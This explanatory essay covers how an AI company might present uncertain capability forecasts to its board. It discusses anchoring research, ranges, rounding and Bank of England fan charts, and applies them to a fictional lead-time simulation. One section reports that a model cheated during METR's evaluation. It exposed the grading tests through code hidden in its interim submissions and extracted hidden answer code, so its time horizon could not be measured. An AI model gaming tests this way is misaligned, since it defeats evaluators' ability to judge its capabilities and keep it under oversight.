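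None of this measures how well the company's models would carry out a cyberattack. Breaking into a system resembles METR's tasks more than open-ended research does, because a break-in has a clear result. But real attackers have to avoid getting caught, and very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. If the threshold concerns attacks on defended networks, the company could test its models on practice networks with active defenders and track the trend in those results alongside the time horizon. If the two trends diverged, the lead time based on the time horizon would deserve less weight.

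### Widening the range by judgement

The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends choosing what to report according to how much of the uncertainty analysts can quantify. If the numbers cover most of the uncertainty, they should be the main message. If substantial doubts remain outside a range, analysts should not present the range as final. If they can quantify little, it may be better to give no figures.

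The fictional company is in the middle position. It has useful data on H and D, but a change of trend could easily matter more than both. Its forecaster can make a rough estimate of that uncertainty by asking informed colleagues how likely the pace is to change, and by how much. Suppose they agree on a 70% chance that the present trend continues, a 20% chance that the doubling time halves and a 10% chance that it doubles. In each run, the simulation now picks one of these three cases before it calculates the lead time.

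| Case | Weight | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 70% | 28% |
| Doubling time halves | 20% | 92% |
| Doubling time doubles | 10% | 1% |
| Combined | 100% | 38% |

The median lead time falls slightly, to about 14 months, while the 80% interval widens from 9–23 months to about 7–26 months. The combined 38% is the sum of each case's chance multiplied by its weight. Each ten percentage points of weight moved from the present trend to the faster one adds about six points to the combined chance, so directors who disagree with the weights can see how changing them would affect the result.

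Weights like these are opinions, and writing them as percentages doesn't make them measurements. Leaving them out would also be a judgement, since it would give a change of trend no chance at all. The company could put it to the board like this:

"If models keep improving at their recent pace, there is a 28% chance that the safeguards will be late. Allowing for a change of pace raises this to about 38%. The increase depends on our forecasters' judgement that the pace has a 20% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of halving."

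The forecaster could give the threshold a range in the same way, for instance 80 to 320 hours. Whether the time horizon tracks the danger is harder to quantify, so the forecaster may have to describe that doubt in words. The Toolkit recommends putting two or three important caveats first and explaining what each means for the decision. For example, "Our models may be able to attack defended networks before they reach 160 hours, so we will test for this every month" gives directors something to approve or question, whereas "The time horizon may not measure hacking ability" is too vague to act on.

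If the company can't estimate its threshold to within a factor of ten, the lead time is uncertain by more than three doublings, or about 13 months, not counting any uncertainty in H or D. The company should then tell the board that it can't yet estimate the lead time, and ask for money to find out at what level of capability the danger begins.

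## Single numbers, ranges and false precision

After allowing for a change of pace, the fictional company's forecaster has three results for the board: a median lead time of 14 months, an 80% interval of 7 to 26 months, and a 38% chance that safeguards needing 12 months of work will be late. All three come from the same simulation, but directors will probably remember whichever one is at the top of the page. If that is the 14-month median, they may conclude the company has two months to spare.

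### How a first number pulls later estimates

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one has seen. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

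People also anchor on numbers they calculate themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. A director who subtracts 12 months from 14 could likewise start from "two months to spare" and adjust too little for the rest of the range.

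Later research confirms the effect but finds that its size varies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect remained large after a correction for unpublished failed experiments. Random numbers had less effect than other anchors. *Anchoring in economics* pooled 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found only a moderate effect.

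*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors influenced estimates less when they carried less information about the answer. A company's forecast carries a good deal of information, so directors will probably move towards it more than towards a random number, and to some extent they should. But holding on to a forecast after the evidence has changed does harm. If the company first told its board that the threshold was 24 months away, and a new measurement then cut the estimate to 14, a director who adjusted only halfway would plan for 19 months.

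Professionals are also prone to anchoring. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found that including a number in the case materials shifted damages and prison terms by 0.58 standard deviations. In some of the experiments they review, participants, including professional judges, moved their sentences towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random.

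Expertise seems to reduce anchoring somewhat. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* compared estate agents with students on an anchoring index, which divides the difference between two groups' estimates by the difference between the anchors they were given. The index was 67% for the agents and 86% for the students. It was 36% for the wheel of fortune, where anchors 55 points apart produced answers 20 points apart. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* trained some of its 567 participants in a visual estimation task and found that they anchored less than the untrained ones. Most directors are experts in running companies rather than in forecasting AI, so they may well anchor more like the students than the agents.

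### Whether a range undoes the anchor

An obvious remedy is to print a range beside the best guess. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*. In most of the studies, people predicted the scores of upcoming sports games, with a possible bonus for accuracy, and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. For an American football game, some read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points in total. Others first read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60, and then the same best prediction. Participants usually had to choose whether to submit their own number or the model's.

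In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow the best guess if they saw the range first than if they saw no range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use a range to check their own guess, and abandon that guess if it falls outside the range.

Ranges may still be useful. The models' forecasts were mostly good, so following them was sensible, and nobody had to prepare for a score at the low end. A range of 7 to 26 months may persuade directors to start work early, even if the number they remember is 14.

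Readers also have to guess how likely the values inside a range are. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns that they may assume every value in a bare range is equally likely, or that the likelihood peaks in the middle if the range comes with a best estimate. Either assumption would mislead the fictional company's board, because the forecast distribution leans towards the early end. A director who spreads the 80% evenly from 7 to 26 months will put the median at 16.5 months instead of 14, and the chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months at about 31% instead of 38%. This is another reason to print the chance of being late.

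The range may be too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, instead of 2%. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from a best estimate and don't move far enough from it in either direction.

They also compared two ways of asking. One group named values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of falling beyond, and it did so 24% of the time. A second group was given such values and estimated the chance that the truth fell beyond them. Their estimates averaged 34%, compared with an actual rate of 26%, so their error was smaller and on the cautious side. The company's forecaster could use both methods with her colleagues, asking for the shortest plausible doubling time and also "How likely is a doubling time under 2.5 months?"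 If the answers disagree, the range needs more discussion before it goes to the board.

### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

A forecaster who says "7 to 26 months" may fear looking ignorant beside a rival who says "14.3 months", and there is some evidence to support that fear. In an experiment by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, participants judged people who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game in which audience members suggested prices, such as $63 or $60. When the players chose advisers from the audience for later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this preference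 follows perceived confidence rather than true expertise, so a charlatan could exploit it.

People have some reason to prefer precise estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. But a simulation will print as many decimals as its user asks for, so directors can't judge how much the forecaster knows from the ".3" in "14.3 months".

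It is less clear whether extra digits also strengthen anchoring. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* summarises earlier research on prices, in which more precise anchors influenced amateurs more strongly, but very precise ones could backfire with experts. The experiment with 1,968 people found little or no effect of precision.

People don't seem to dislike uncertainty itself. In the 11 studies (4,806 participants) reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. A forecaster can therefore write "We estimate a 40% chance" rather than "We're not sure, but perhaps 40%".

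Directors may disagree about whether a confident forecast shows expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it. Overstating certainty could therefore lose the trust of the directors most likely to check the calculation.

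Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range for a published statistic did not reduce trust in the source, according to Gaertig and Simmons. *Paper summary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the study's five surveys, which used figures such as the number of unemployed people in the UK or of tigers in India. One survey repeated the experiment with 1,050 British adults under a plan registered in advance. In another, BBC News ran three versions of an article on new employment statistics in October 2019, and 1,700 readers answered questions about it. Gaertig and Simmons also cite a 2016 study by Joslyn and LeClerc on climate projections, which are closer to capability forecasts than published statistics are. People in that study trusted the scientists more when the estimate came with a 90% interval.

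These findings are reassuring, but they mostly concern the public and fairly modest ranges. The upper end of the football range was twice the lower end, whereas 26 months is almost four times 7 months. A range that wide is more likely to contain the outcome, but directors may still take it as an admission that the company doesn't know. The findings also concern uncertainty that the forecaster can quantify. AI companies sometimes have to say that the evidence itself is poor, and *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about what happens when experts do this.

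### Three figures for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it used code hidden in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. On another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. The last column below shows what the fictional company's formula gives for each result, with its threshold of 160 hours and doubling time of four months.

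| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | None: threshold already crossed |

METR's standard method is to mark cheating as failure, so a company could have followed the usual procedure and reported 11.3 hours with an interval. That interval would still have misled directors, because it covers only the uncertainty within one way of scoring. The middle figure's interval is instead very wide, running up to more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating meant losing the data from several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone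 barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, two readings that nobody would average.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion is more useful to a board than any of the three figures because directors can learn from it which side of the threshold the model is probably on. It is also harder to check because it rests on METR's judgement and partly on OpenAI's own data.

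### The year in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might overtake people within a few years. Many readers took the year in its title as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* states that the scenario's writers were never confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work, would arrive in 2027. That was their mode, the single most likely year. The median was later because the distribution had a long tail of later dates. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

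Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 two months before publication. By January 2026, his median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Newspapers then reported that the experts had postponed their forecast, with the Guardian using the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

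The medians had moved, but several articles compared the old mode with a new median or a similar figure. If "2027" means the middle of that year, a change from 2027 to December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. The forecasters call the comparison wrong but concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. Even in August 2026, on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said of the scenario's dates that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

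A company could easily cause the same confusion in its own boardroom. If the present trend continues, the fictional company's median lead time is about 15 months, but its mode is about 13. If one page gave the mode and the next gave the median, directors would see the lead time grow by two months only because the statistic had changed. The company should always use the median, because it is simple to interpret as the date that the threshold is equally likely to come before or after. The mode is not as meaningful for a decision, because it only identifies the most likely month, and even that month is unlikely.

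### Whether a probability is itself false precision

The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), his main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws ten years ahead as a single figure with no measure of uncertainty. Manski speculated that the office's analysts may think members of Congress can't deal with ranges, though British budget estimates include them.

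Two of the habits he lists apply to capability forecasts. "Dueling certitudes" are contradictory predictions based on different assumptions. Forecasters produce them when they start their trends in different years and each give the board only a single date. "Model shopping" means looking for a model that supports a conclusion already chosen, such as that the company has plenty of time to prepare.

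Manski fears that people who have to take such numbers at face value may eventually stop believing any of them, though this is an argument rather than a finding. He says the budget office has an admirable reputation for impartiality, so its single figures have not destroyed trust in it so far. An AI company has less of a reputation to rely on, and its directors could see a date forecast with confidence turn out wrong within a year.

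A more radical objection is that any percentage based on judgement is falsely precise. American intelligence agencies took this view in a 2007 report on Iraq, writing that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The objection could also apply to the fictional forecaster's 20% chance that the pace will double, since nobody has observed 100 similar situations and counted how often it did.

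Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) that decision-makers who aren't told how sure the experts are will guess, and may guess wrong. His example is from 2005, when public health experts were worried about bird flu. In a survey before a meeting, most of them put the chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed the health experts' concern and assumed the probability was high. The concern was actually about how deadly the disease would be. He adds that most people like numerical expressions of uncertainty and understand their main message, and that vague words cause more misunderstanding.

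Fischhoff's reply is a convincing reason to give directors a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is accurate. As he says, a single event can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, so directors will have no quick way to tell whether 38% was right. The reply also doesn't settle how many digits to print.

### How far to round

The forecaster can check how many digits are meaningful by changing her inputs slightly. Her 38% assumes a 20% chance that the pace doubles. With 15%, the result would be 35%, and with 25%, it would be 41%. Her colleagues can hardly distinguish a 20% chance from one of 15% or 25%, so the "8" in 38% is not meaningful and she should write "about 40%". The Toolkit similarly recommends 40% rather than 38.7% when the uncertainty is greater than one percentage point.

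Too much rounding removes information that directors need. For the roofer, a $200 tarpaulin is worth buying if the chance of rain exceeds 4%. Rounding to the nearest 5% would turn both 3% and 6% into 5%, so he would buy the tarpaulin even at 3%, when it isn't worth the money. Rounding to the nearest 10% would turn 4% into zero. Small probabilities therefore need finer steps than large ones. For the board page, rounding to the nearest 5% is reasonable between 10% and 90%, with whole percentages outside that range.

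Rounding can also exaggerate changes. If the company rounded to the nearest 10%, a move from 34% to 36% would appear as a jump from 30% to 40%. Rounding to the nearest 5% reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since 37% becomes 35% and 38% becomes 40%. When the printed figure changes, the forecaster should say whether new evidence or only rounding changed it. She should also keep the unrounded results on the second page and use them in any further calculation, because the errors from rounding at every step add up.

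Rounding should not determine whether the company is over its limit. Suppose the board will tolerate a 35% chance of being late, and the forecaster's plausible results run from 35% to 41%. "About 40%" then sounds more clearly over the limit than it is. She could write, "Our estimate is about 40%, but under slightly different assumptions it would be at your limit of 35%."

Whole months are precise enough for the lead time, and a date such as "3 March" would be far too precise. The early end of the range needs more careful rounding than the late end, because rounding 7 months to "about half a year" takes a month off the case the company most needs to plan for. Calling 26 months "about two years" changes little, since the safeguards would be ready long before then.

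### What comes first

Directors will anchor on whichever number they see first. If the page opens with "about 40%", they may adjust too little when the next forecast differs. That probability is still the best number to put first, because the board can compare it directly with its limit. The page should also give the chance that the event won't happen, about 60%, beside it, as the Toolkit recommends, so that directors see both framings.

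The range for the lead time comes next, and then the median. METR has used this order in its own summaries. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, gave a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. The sports studies suggest that this order won't stop readers from following the point estimate, but it gives some protection when others pass the forecast on. The Toolkit warns that later documents tend to keep central numbers and drop caveats, and someone who copies only the first half of METR's sentence will still copy the range.

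Leaving the median out altogether would be a mistake. Directors who want one date would probably take the middle of the range, which is two and a half months too late. The fictional company's page could therefore begin like this:

"We estimate a 40% chance that the stronger safeguards will be late and a 60% chance that they will be ready in time. They will take 12 months to build. We expect our models to reach the threshold in 7 to 26 months, with a one-in-ten chance of it happening sooner and a one-in-ten chance of it happening later. It is as likely to happen before 14 months as after."

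If the company's next model cheated as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the page should open with the failed measurement and what it means for the decision, before any of these numbers. For instance: "We could not measure this model reliably. Depending on how we score its cheating, it is either 15 months from the threshold or already past it. We ask the board to hold the release until we have repeated the tests."

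## Drawing projected capability as a fan chart

The fictional company's board page opens with a 40% chance of being late and a lead time of 7 to 26 months. A fan chart can show directors how the two are related. It is a line chart whose forecast widens into shaded bands, each with a stated probability. Central banks have used fan charts for inflation forecasts since the 1990s and have had time to find their problems.

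### How the Bank of England built its fan

The Bank of England published its first *Inflation Report* in February 1993, with a chart showing a central line and one shaded band around it. According to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), the band extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. Inflation would normally land inside the band just over half the time. Readers often mistook the edges for the highest and lowest possible values and gave too much weight to small changes in the central line.

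The Bank therefore replaced this chart with a fan in February 1996, though other sources give earlier dates. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), dates the Bank's fan charts to 1993, which is right only if the single band counts as a fan. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, dates them to 1992 in his review of the Bank's forecasting, but the *Inflation Report* did not yet exist.

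To draw its fan chart of inflation, the Bank of England needed a central path, a width and a skew. The members of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, agreed on the assumptions they found most likely, and the Bank's staff worked out the path of inflation that would follow. The central path was therefore the mode, or most likely outcome. It also assumed that interest rates would stay constant, so the fan left out uncertainty about the Bank's own decisions. A capability fan similarly has to assume a training schedule.

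The fan's starting width was based on the forecast errors of the previous ten years. The committee could then widen the fan if it thought the future was more uncertain than the past, or narrow it if it thought the future was less uncertain.

The skew came from judgements about particular risks. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it. For such a risk, the staff simulated inflation under the alternative assumption and the committee gave that assumption a probability. A 20% chance of an extra percentage point of inflation would put the mean 0.2 points above the mode.

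The staff then needed a curve with the chosen mode, width and skew. They used the two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, gives the formula in a convenient form and corrects the sign of the skew in the Bank's own version:

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) for x up to μ

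f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) for x above μ

A = 2 / (√(2π) × (σ₁ + σ₂))

Here μ is the mode, σ₁ is the spread below it and σ₂ is the spread above it. The constant A scales the two halves so that they meet at the mode and the probabilities add up to one. The mean lies above the mode by about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁), and the chance of an outcome below the mode is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

According to Wallis's figures, the Bank's November 1997 forecast for inflation a year later had a mode of 2.19%, a mean of 2.72% and a standard deviation of 0.75 points. That makes σ₁ about 0.38 and σ₂ about 1.05, so the Bank gave inflation a 27% chance of falling below the mode, its "most likely" value. Actual inflation was 2.53%.

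The darkest band of the fan, which contains the mode, had a 10% chance of containing the outcome. Each further pair of paler bands, one on either side, added another 10% until the fan covered 90%. The remaining 10% was the chance of an outcome outside the fan, so its edges did not mark the limits of what could happen. These probabilities apply to one date at a time. Inflation is less likely to stay inside the fan at every date for two years than to be inside it on any one date.

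The staff placed the edges of each band at two values that were equally likely. In a skewed fan, the two bands of the same colour therefore have different widths and probabilities, and the median may lie outside the darkest band. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode understates average inflation when the risks are mostly on the upside. He proposed central intervals, which leave equal probability above and below the band. Central intervals suit a board page better because directors can read an 80% band as leaving a one-in-ten chance of a higher value and a one-in-ten chance of a lower one.

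### Whether the fans had the right width

The Bank had trouble getting the width of its fans right, even with ten years of forecast errors to work from. Wallis checked 22 of its year-ahead forecasts, published from August 1997 to November 2002. With fans of the right width, inflation would have landed in the middle half of the distribution about 11 times. It did so 15 times, which suggests the fans were too wide. Wallis blamed the use of errors from too far back, when Britain had a different monetary policy and more volatile inflation.

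Luck could also explain part of this result. If the forecasts were independent, fans of exactly the right width would contain 15 or more of 22 outcomes in their middle half about 7% of the time. The chance is higher here because year-ahead forecasts published three months apart share most of the same surprises. The Bank's own check, *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), found that outcomes were spread broadly in line with the bands at most forecast horizons, but warned that six years of fans were too few for strong conclusions.

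A company would need a long time to build a comparable record. If it started forecasting today and published a new fan chart every quarter, after two years it could compare only five year-ahead forecasts with outcomes, and its models might already have passed the threshold.

### The case for dropping fan charts

In April 2024, Bernanke recommended in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the Bank stop publishing its fan charts. He had watched the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee at work and conducted about 60 interviews inside and outside the Bank. He thought past forecast errors were a defensible starting point for the fans, but the committee's adjustments to their width and skew seemed to have little or no basis in data, so the charts gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment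 without working out how a change in one should affect the others.

Bernanke also complained that hardly anyone used the fan charts. The media rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in them. He proposed replacing them with a record of the Bank's past errors, a discussion of the main risks and, where useful, alternative scenarios. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

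Bernanke's recommendation to retire the fan chart was one of the main themes in responses from academics, market economists and business analysts, according to *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026). The BIS survey found that almost 75% of 25 central banks still published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019, though some had made them less prominent. Bernanke reported that most of the six banks he compared with the Bank of England did not produce any, but the BIS looked at a larger group. Neither count shows whether readers understand the charts, since a central bank may keep publishing them out of habit.

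Bernanke's point about lack of attention matters less for a company, because its directors will see the chart in a meeting and can question the person who drew it. His point about judgement matters more, because the Bank at least started from a record of its errors, while the fictional forecaster's range depends heavily on her colleagues' opinions about a change of pace. Without such a record, the company also can't adopt his main substitute, a chart of past errors.

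The criticism about separate fans also applies to a company with several thresholds. If AI starts to speed up AI research, models may approach both the cyberattack and biological weapons thresholds sooner than expected. Directors who see two separate fans, each showing a 20% chance that the company will be late, may multiply the two chances and conclude that the chance of being late on both is 4%. If a common speed-up is the main risk, the chance of being late on both could be close to 20%.

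### How people read six kinds of chart

*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Bernanke was right that fan charts convey little. The Bank of England published the working paper in July 2026 as research in progress. In the first part, the researchers showed charts of invented inflation data to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Participants could earn a bonus for correct answers. Between 138 and 164 members of the public and, on average, fewer than 40 experts saw each format.

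There were six formats. The point forecast was a bare line. The fan had bands for 70% and 90%. The range had dotted lines enclosing 99% of outcomes. The box-and-whisker plot had a box for the middle 50% and whiskers out to 99%. The dot plot showed nine forecasters' best guesses. The speedometer was a dial with a probability printed on each coloured zone.

About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts could find the most likely value, whatever the format. Differences appeared when people had to say how likely inflation was to be between two given values, choosing from broad answers such as "50%–74%".

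| Format | Public, correct | Experts, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 50% | 80% |
| Speedometer | 42% | 65% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 42% | 29% |
| Range | 17% | 6% |
| Point forecast | No probability to read | No probability to read |
| Dot plot | No probability to read | No probability to read |

Half of the public thought the bare line showed little uncertainty, when the right answer was that they couldn't tell. More than three-quarters gave a specific probability for the point forecast or dot plot, though neither contained one. The dot plot result doesn't apply to quantile dotplots, in which each dot represents an equally likely outcome rather than one forecaster's opinion. A board page that showed only the median path to 160 hours would probably make some directors too confident in it.

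The range may have scored low because the question didn't suit the chart. The researchers marked one common answer as wrong while conceding that it was "understandable", and experts did even worse with the range than the public did. The experiment didn't test a range in words, such as "7 to 26 months, with a one-in-ten chance of it happening sooner".

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fans performed best overall, but that conclusion depends partly on people liking them. The public rated the fan 4.1 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.9 for the bare line and 3.3 for the speedometer. On the researchers' combined scores for accuracy alone, the speedometer did slightly better than the fan with the public. Half of the public also misread the fan, so a company can't rely on it to convey a probability.

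### What happened after a forecast missed

The second part of the experiment tested how people responded when a forecast turned out to be wrong. The abstract gives the sample as 1,600 participants, but the tables have 1,598 observations at two per person, so about 800 people took part. They saw 12 years of invented inflation figures and forecast the next three years themselves. Then they saw the central bank's forecast, either as a bare line or as a fan, and could revise their own. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount, and could revise again. Finally they saw the bank's new forecast and could revise once more. They earned more if their forecasts were accurate.

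At first, 65% of the forecasts for the last year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. The share rose to 90% after people saw the central bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss and recovered to 84% with the new forecast.

At first, people who saw a fan stayed about 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) further from the bank's forecast than people who saw a line. After the most damaging misses, which were large and pushed inflation upwards and away from the bank's longer-term forecast, they stayed about 25 basis points closer. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy, because the forecaster loses a little influence at first but keeps much more of it after a bad miss.

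The evidence for this protection is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The conclusion gives the two effects as 5 and 26 basis points, and describes the second as the benefit after all large "unlucky" misses. In the results table, the benefit after all of these misses is 12 basis points, and it reaches 25 only after upward misses. In an alternative analysis comparing different people, instead of each person with themselves, even the benefit after upward misses was only about 16. The conclusion also says the protection lasted after the bank's new forecast, but by then the difference was no longer statistically significant.

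The fans did less to correct overconfidence. The researchers asked for lower and upper bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% of people gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation figures. A fan that covered 90% of outcomes widened the average range from about 80% of the width of that middle half to about 90%, while a 70% fan had no clear effect at that stage. Most people were therefore still far too confident after seeing a fan. The payments may have contributed, since people earned more for a narrower range if it contained the outcome.

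None of the participants were directors, and inflation is more familiar to the public than an AI model's time horizon. A bigger difference is that the central bank in the experiment made the best possible forecasts. They had no bias, and its 90% fans contained 90% of simulated outcomes, so participants were right to stay close to its forecasts after a miss.

A company's forecaster may be wrong about the trend itself. If a model improves much faster than the median path, directors may take reassurance from the fan that such a surprise was always possible, when they should be asking whether the trend has changed. The fan protects a good forecaster from blame after bad luck, but it could also protect a bad one. To help prevent this, the forecaster could write under the chart which result would make her reconsider the trend.

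### Drawing the company's fan

The forecaster already has everything she needs in her simulation. Each run has a current time horizon, H, and a doubling time, D, including the weights for a change of pace. After t months, the time horizon in that run is H × 2^(t/D). She can draw the fan like this:

1. Plot the measured time horizons of the company's past models as dots, with a bar for the interval around each.
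2. For each future month, calculate the time horizon in every run and sort the results.
3. Mark the value that a tenth of the runs fall below, the middle value and the value that a tenth exceed. Join each of these up from month to month to get the lower edge, the median and the upper edge.
4. Draw a horizontal line at the threshold of 160 hours and a vertical line at month 12, when the safeguards should be ready.
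5. Where the two lines cross, print the share of runs above the threshold.

| Months from now | Lower edge | Median | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 | 16 hours | 39 hours | 120 hours |
| 12 | 34 hours | 115 hours | 900 hours |
| 18 | 67 hours | 330 hours | 7,200 hours |

The fan has width at month 0 because the company doesn't know exactly how capable its present model is. The Bank of England's fan charts also began with an estimate of the current quarter, since the official inflation figures come out late. By month 18, the upper edge is more than 100 times the lower edge, so the chart needs an axis on which each doubling has the same height.

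The upper edge of the fan crosses the threshold line after about 7 months, the median after 14 and the lower edge after 26. Directors can find these lead times, which are also given at the top of the page, by following the threshold line across the fan. The crossings match the 80% interval because there is a one-in-ten chance that capability is above the upper edge and a one-in-ten chance that it is below the lower edge. They generally would not match if the two edges were equally likely values, as in the Bank's charts.

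Directors can see from the chart only that the chance of the safeguards being late is between 10% and 50%, because at month 12 the 160-hour threshold lies between the median of 115 hours and the upper edge of 900 hours. The forecaster should therefore print "about 40% chance that the safeguards will be late" beside the crossing.

The forecaster doesn't need the Bank's two-piece normal distribution, because her weights for a faster and a slower pace already skew the sorted runs. Bernanke thought fully consistent fans would take hundreds of simulations of the Bank's economic model, which he considered impractical. A spreadsheet can run the capability formula thousands of times, so she can show exactly how each judgement changes the fan. That answers his complaint that the Bank's adjustments were hard to trace, but the weights are still opinions.

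She also has no past forecast errors to set the width from. She could instead fit the trend only to models released before 2025, forecast the later ones and measure the errors. But she would have few models to check, and the errors would come from an earlier period. The Bank's fans were too wide because inflation had become calmer. If AI progress has become faster or less steady, errors from earlier years could make a capability fan too narrow. Using these errors to check the width would be safer than using them to set it.

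Two pale areas outside the fan, labelled "1 chance in 10 of more" and "1 chance in 10 of less", would make it harder to mistake the edges for limits. The experiment gives some reason to go further and show 90% of outcomes. But then the edges of the chart would no longer match the 80% interval in the text, and directors would have two different ranges to keep apart. The company could put a note like this underneath:

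"This chart assumes our current training schedule. We based the fan's width on estimates and judgement because we don't yet have past forecasts to check it against. If a model reaches 120 hours within six months, we will review the trend."

The 120-hour threshold is the upper edge of the fan at month 6, so there is about a one-in-ten chance of triggering this review even if the forecast is sound. That seems an acceptable chance of a false alarm in exchange for an early warning.

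### When the last measurement is only a minimum

A fan chart starts from the capability of the latest model, which tests can't always measure precisely. In May 2026, METR gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds on nearly all of the longest tasks, the results can't show whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 100.

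If the forecaster plots such a result as an ordinary dot at 16 hours, she presents a minimum as a best estimate, which can only make the company look safer than it is. If time horizons double every four months, a model at 16 hours is about 13 months from the 160-hour threshold. If the model's true time horizon is 32 hours, the threshold is about 9 months away, and if it is 64 hours, about 5 months.

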